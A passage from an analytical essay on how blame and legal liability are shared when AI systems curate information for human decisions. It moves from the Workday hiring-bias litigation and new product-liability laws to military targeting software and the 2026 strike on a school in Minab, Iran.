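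In June she also let claims under California's own anti-discrimination law proceed, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if its customers were. Under California law, an agent is directly liable for its own part in activities that the law regulates. This rule is closer to a moral judgement than most liability rules are, because it depends on what the vendor itself did.

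No court has decided whether Workday's software disadvantages older, Black or disabled applicants, or whether it performed the functions Mobley alleges. When Lin ruled on Workday's motions to dismiss, she had to assume that Mobley's factual claims were true. Her rulings in his favour therefore show only that a vendor can be liable.

Some of the best evidence may stay secret. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over the data from its own bias tests. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results. Companies might test less if opponents could read every result. But the ruling makes it harder to find out what a designer knew, and blame often depends on that knowledge. It also gives companies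 a reason to run their tests through their lawyers.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the collective and to refuse a broader class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says that the case concerns three features, that two companies built them using different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained for the case doesn't include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

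If Workday is right about the expert, the age claim is at risk, because nobody can prove that a tool disadvantages people over 40 without knowing or estimating who is over 40. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation dates could be used as a substitute for age.

Workday also argues that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a biased ranking could halve an applicant's chance of an interview and still leave nearly all applications ending in rejection or silence. If the ranking cut the interview rate from one in 50 applications to one in 100, someone who applied to 100 employers would get about one interview instead of two. To detect that difference, the plaintiffs would need to compare interview rates across thousands of applications,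 and Workday's platform holds much of that data.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, the people who joined could still sue individually, though few are likely to find it worth the cost.

### Product liability and the autonomy defence

Mobley had to fit a software company into a definition of "employer" that Congress wrote long before such software existed. Other laws apply more directly to designers, but each leaves out much of what happens when curated information shapes a decision.

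The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

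Suppose a hospital's AI summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, and a doctor who relies on it prescribes penicillin. If the patient sues the software's maker, the directive does not let the maker pay her less because the doctor should have checked the full record. The maker can try to recover part of the money from the doctor or the hospital afterwards. Workday's defence, by contrast, rests mainly on the choice made by the person who signs the decision.

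The maker might argue that a misleading summary can't be a defective product because the directive doesn't treat information as a product. The stronger response is that the patient is complaining about the software that produced the summary, but courts have not yet settled how far that argument applies.

The directive would not help Mobley or the claimant whose disability payment the agency cut. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of some data. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves, yet they are the main harms caused by most of the formal decisions for which AI now curates information, such as those on hiring, credit and benefits.

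California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, covers any kind of harm. A company sued over an AI system it developed, modified or used may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault.

That last exception matters when a person signs the decision. Workday argues that human recruiters rejected the applicants, not that its software acted alone, and AB 316 leaves that argument open. The statute therefore doesn't stop a designer from blaming the signer, or a deployer from blaming the designer.

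Connecticut passed a narrower rule for hiring, which took effect in October 2026. As Mills describes it, an employer can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by saying that it used an automated tool. The state's human rights commission may take anti-bias testing into account. The rule doesn't settle the vendor's liability.

### Who pays and who is to blame

Lin's explanation of why vendors can be liable shows how much legal agency differs from blame. In 1993 the appeals court above hers had ruled that individual supervisors are not personally liable under two of the laws Mobley relies on. It reasoned that Congress wanted to spare those with limited resources, and that an employer who has to pay will make its own staff comply. Lin replied that Workday is not an individual with limited resources, and that its customers allegedly don't control it tightly.

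A company's resources don't affect whether it did wrong. A recruiter who knowingly keeps using an unfair ranking is to blame, but under those two laws only her employer and perhaps the vendor would pay. In *Staub*, too, the plaintiff sued the hospital, not the two people who resented his military service.

Control is closer to what matters morally. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing costs on whoever can avoid accidents most cheaply. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software. If one of its models does disadvantage older people, Workday could correct it once, while each customer would have to discover the problem in its own, much smaller set of applicants. But the party that could have prevented a harm most cheaply may have had no reason to expect it, and a disparate-impact claim doesn't depend on whether it did.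 A vendor that tested its software thoroughly and missed an unusual pattern could lose in court without deserving blame.

Lin's contrast between Workday's software and a spreadsheet is a better guide to attributability than to blame. The spreadsheet applies a preference that the employer chose and typed in. If the criteria for a good match come from Workday's software instead, the judgement behind the resulting list began with Workday. Attributing that judgement is harder if the software learns from each employer's past choices. Mobley alleges that one tool detects when an employer disfavours a protected group and recommends fewer people from that group. Workday could then say that it only carried out its customers' wishes, though a customer may never have known that it had expressed any.

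The parties can also shift the cost of damages by contract. A vendor could require the employers it serves to reimburse any damages it has to pay, but a vendor that knew its ranking was unfair would be just as much to blame as before.

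## Military target lists approved by officers

An officer who approves an air strike can't undo it, whereas an employer can reconsider an applicant whom its software ranked too low. The officer also depends more than a recruiter on other people's selection of facts, since few officers ever see the building or person they approve as a target.

### From sensor data to a signature

Satellites, drones, radar and intercepted communications produce far more data than anyone can read. In the American system, a target that planners choose in advance goes through roughly five steps:

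1. Analysts decide what a building is and who uses it, and enter this in a database.
2. Staff nominate the building for a target list and rank it against other targets.
3. Other staff check it against newer intelligence and a no-strike list of protected places such as schools and hospitals, and military lawyers review it.
4. Planners choose the weapon, the unit that will use it and the time of the attack.
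5. An officer with the necessary authority approves the strike.

US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System for several of these steps in the 2026 war against Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combines radar, imagery and intercepts into one picture of the battlefield, finds the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes how to attack it. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that Maven can suggest targets and that language models such as Anthropic's Claude summarise documents for it. The approving officer is the signer, the military is the deployer and Palantir designed the software. But the military's analysts supply much of the data, so they also shape what the officer sees.

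Information can disappear at any of these steps. An analyst may write a note in one database that has no matching field in the next. Records can also become outdated. A building stays on the list as a barracks until somebody changes the entry, even if the soldiers left years ago.

An outdated record can look reliable. Its coordinates may be accurate to within a few metres, so the officer knows where the missile will land but not who is inside. Agreement between sources can also mislead. If two independent sources are each wrong about one building in ten, both will be wrong about the same building only one time in a hundred. If the second source copied its entries from the first, both will be wrong about the same one building in ten, and the officer will still see two sources that agree.

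Sparrow's case of a pilot misled by an icon has a real precedent. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Crootof (2026) writes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the ship's combat system had given the airliner a fighter jet's icon, and that the crew trusted it despite contrary data. Navy investigators put more weight on the crew's errors. The ship's recordings showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending, so they also misread information the system had got right.

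### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call on an Israeli system called Lavender. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that it scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 as suspected militants. The number of people marked depended on where the army set the threshold.

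These officers said that early in the war, the army let them act on Lavender's list without examining the intelligence behind each name. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The officers also said the army had checked a sample by hand and found the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of those names were mistakes. A reviewer can only detect an error by checking something that would be different if the system were wrong. Checking that the target was a man would catch cases where Lavender had picked a woman, since the armed groups had no women in those roles, but it could not catch a male civilian whose phone or contacts resembled a militant's.

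The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently examine whether each target is lawful.

The two accounts conflict over what the software does, and outsiders can't determine which is right. They conflict less over the review, because the IDF described its rules while the officers described what they did. The officers' anonymous testimony is hard to verify, but it makes their own conduct look bad. The IDF could answer part of the question by publishing how long its staff spent on each approval. Similar records showed that Cigna's reviews took an average of 1.2 seconds.

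If the officers' account is accurate, they have a weaker excuse than most signers in other fields. The benefits caseworker did not know that a letter was missing. An officer who has heard that one name in ten is wrong, and who approves dozens a day without checking the evidence, knows that some of the people he approves for killing are probably civilians. The commanders who allowed this also knew it and could have required a longer check.

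### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, an air attack destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were calling parents to collect their children. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that the research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The school shared a walled compound with a Revolutionary Guard base and had been part of the base until the Iranians fenced it off and converted it more than a decade earlier.

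In March, Michigan Public (2026) carried a report in which an unnamed official said a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault. The government has not publicly accepted that finding. President Trump said in late June that he didn't think it was "us".

*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, published by KSL, cites two people briefed on the preliminary findings who said that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had created the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. One analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike. A US official told AP that the discovery had not spread widely enough between agencies and that the people who developed the targets didn't know about it. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes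 a missed note and systems that did not communicate with each other. Air Force Times notes that anyone with an internet connection could have found the school, which had its own website and was active on social media.

O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, summarises press reports that cite US officials and attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Someone who read the analyst's note and ignored it would be much more to blame than someone whose software never displayed it. The public evidence on the note fits the second case better.

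The Pentagon's findings could settle this, but as of 26 November it had not released them. It opened a formal investigation in March and planned to interview everyone from the strike's planners to those who carried it out. By early July, investigators had done much of the work and Central Command was reviewing the results. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said they would come out "when the appropriate time is right". CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On 13 July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A Senate committee had already voted to restrict Hegseth's travel funds until he released them, according to Amnesty International USA. By comparison,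 after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened.

### The AI's part is not established

Nobody has established whether AI played any part in the Minab strike. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame, and that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The Decoder described a larger role for Claude, writing that it ran inside Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. A source close to Anthropic denied that Claude drew up target lists, according to Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*.

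Even if Claude did suggest 1,000 targets, this one may have come from somewhere else. Albergotti's military sources think the compound was probably on a list that US staff had compiled over decades, and they blame the human analysts who failed to notice the school. They add that software comparing old and new satellite images might have detected the new walls and separate entrance. If they are right, the military may have used too little AI on this target, though it is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison.

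The reports of over-reliance could also be true even if no AI chose the school. Staff might have skipped a manual check because Maven displayed the compound alongside hundreds of properly verified targets, which would have made an old human error look like current information.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has denied that AI picks the targets (Stan, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). He said its use would not have violated the company's policies, because a human made the final decision.

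Amodei may be right about the policies, but that doesn't show that Claude had no influence. A human also made the final decision on the disability payment, after reading a summary that left out a letter. Palantir's denial covers less than it may seem to, because a system can work as designed and still pass on a wrong record.

International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reports that the testing company Vals AI later ran simulations in which Claude Opus 5.5 marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69% to 72% of trials. The result is a reason to worry about using that model for targeting, but it isn't evidence of what a different model did in February.

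### What a commander answers for

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes that other people committed. Three things have to be true:

1. The people who committed the crime were under the commander's effective control.
2. The commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or about to.
3. The commander failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it or to have them punished.

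The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) contains this rule. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the court, but customary international law, which binds all states, includes a similar one.

The doctrine stops a general from escaping blame by not asking what the troops are doing. But it requires a crime by a subordinate, and Minab may not have involved one. Attacking civilians is a war crime if the attackers intend it. If everyone involved honestly believed that the school was part of a naval base, none of them committed that crime, so their commander is not liable for it under the doctrine.

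In their account of Lavender, the officers described knowingly accepting a risk to civilians, which raises the harder legal question of whether recklessness is enough for a crime. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in *Galić* (2003) that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Lawyers usually read the ICC's statute as requiring more than recklessness.

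A data system's error can't be the missing crime, because a system that displays a school as a barracks, as Maven might, has no intention to kill children. A commander can have the software corrected, but can't order it to obey the law or put it on trial. The people who maintain the data can be subordinates, but leaving a record out of date is not a war crime. The DIA is also outside Central Command's chain of command. The officials with authority over both are the defense secretary and the president.

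Some legal scholars would extend the doctrine. Writing about autonomous weapons in 2016, Geoffrey Corn argued that responsibility should reach the officials who approve a system for use, because their testing and procurement decisions strongly affect whether it will comply with the law. In 2017, Peter Margulies proposed that commanders should have a duty of "dynamic diligence", continually monitoring and adjusting such weapons. Applied to target databases, Corn's approach could make the official who certified the data responsible for strikes that resulted from its known defects, and Margulies's would require commanders to check samples of the records throughout a campaign.

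These proposals put the duty on people who can change the system, but the right penalty is hard to choose. Convicting someone of a war crime because they approved a poor database would treat carelessness like complicity in murder, and after a disaster almost any defect can look like one they should have known about. A charge of dereliction of duty, which can cover negligence under American military law, seems a better fit. The US military has seldom brought even that charge. After its 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, it disciplined 16 people and charged none with a crime. It disciplined nobody over the 2021 Kabul strike.

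Crootof agrees that people who don't act wilfully should not face criminal liability for acts of war, but argues that this leaves a loophole for accidents. Neither international nor American law gives the victims of an accidental strike a remedy, and military contractors are protected from product liability. Crootof therefore wants a way to compensate civilians that doesn't depend on convicting anyone. A family in Minab could then receive an official admission and some money even if every soldier involved was innocent.

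A state can also break the law without any individual committing a crime. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and failing to do so is itself a violation. Looking up a fixed site that had been on a list for years was surely feasible. Deciding how much verification AI-assisted targeting requires is harder. In recommendations sent to the UN secretary-general in April 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for human control and judgement in decisions that put lives at risk. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), by Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, examines how such systems affect legal judgements throughout the targeting process. Examining the whole process is the right approach for Minab, because the important mistake may have happened years before anyone approved the strike.

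### The officer, the commander and the database

The officer who approved the Minab strike probably saw a target that lawyers and analysts had already accepted. If the screen described the building only as part of a naval base, the officer had little reason to doubt it and deserves little blame. The officer would deserve more blame if the screen also showed that nobody had reviewed the entry for years, or if the officer knew that the target list contained old errors, because ignorance doesn't excuse someone who is at fault for it, as with the insurance doctors. Reviewers who were supposed to confirm the target in the last 24 to 48 hours had a more specific duty to look for changes. They too may have had only old information, and Albergotti's sources say that reviewers without images to compare would have had little reason for doubt.

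The commander who set the pace had more control. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Sankar, whose company sells the software, said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. By his figures, and assuming 40-hour weeks, the planning work per strike has fallen from four hours to about 14 seconds. Planning a strike is different from verifying its target, so these figures don't show that anyone checked the school for only 14 seconds. But a military that saves thousands of hours on planning can use some of them to check targets.

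Spending half an hour checking each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which 63 people could do in one eight-hour day. In an emergency, a commander might not have that day. But the United States and Israel chose when to start this war, so their commanders could have ordered the check before the first strike. Needing to hit many sites at once, before Iran could hide its weapons or fire back, would be a good reason to attack quickly, but a poor reason not to check fixed buildings beforehand.

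Speed could explain why the last review missed the error, but not why the record stayed wrong for years. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets, and that mistakes will follow. Whether that happened at Minab depends on how many targets each reviewer had and how long they spent on this one. The Pentagon presumably knows both.

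A commander's blame also depends on what they had heard about the data. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told AP that people there knew the no-strike list was out of date. A commander who knew this and still ordered 1,000 strikes without another check would have been reckless. Bryant also said Hegseth's cuts to the office stopped its work updating the list. If so, Hegseth shares responsibility for the state of the list in February. But the list was already out of date when Bryant worked there, and the analyst's note may go back to 2019, so earlier officials also failed to fix the problem.

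The people who maintained the database had the best chance to prevent the strike. Military experts told Albergotti that the school would have come off the target list if anyone had identified it there as a school. One analyst had already done the hard part by identifying the school. That analyst deserves little blame for assuming that a note in an official system would reach the people who needed it, unless earlier notes had also failed to reach them. A manager who knew that the systems didn't exchange such notes and didn't fix this deserves much more blame.

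The DIA could say that it had other priorities. Iran's navy had ranked below Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, according to The New York Times. An agency with too few analysts has to neglect something, and neglecting the navy may have been reasonable. The DIA should still have warned Central Command that it had not checked its naval entries recently. If it did, more of the blame belongs to whoever received the warning and used the coordinates anyway.
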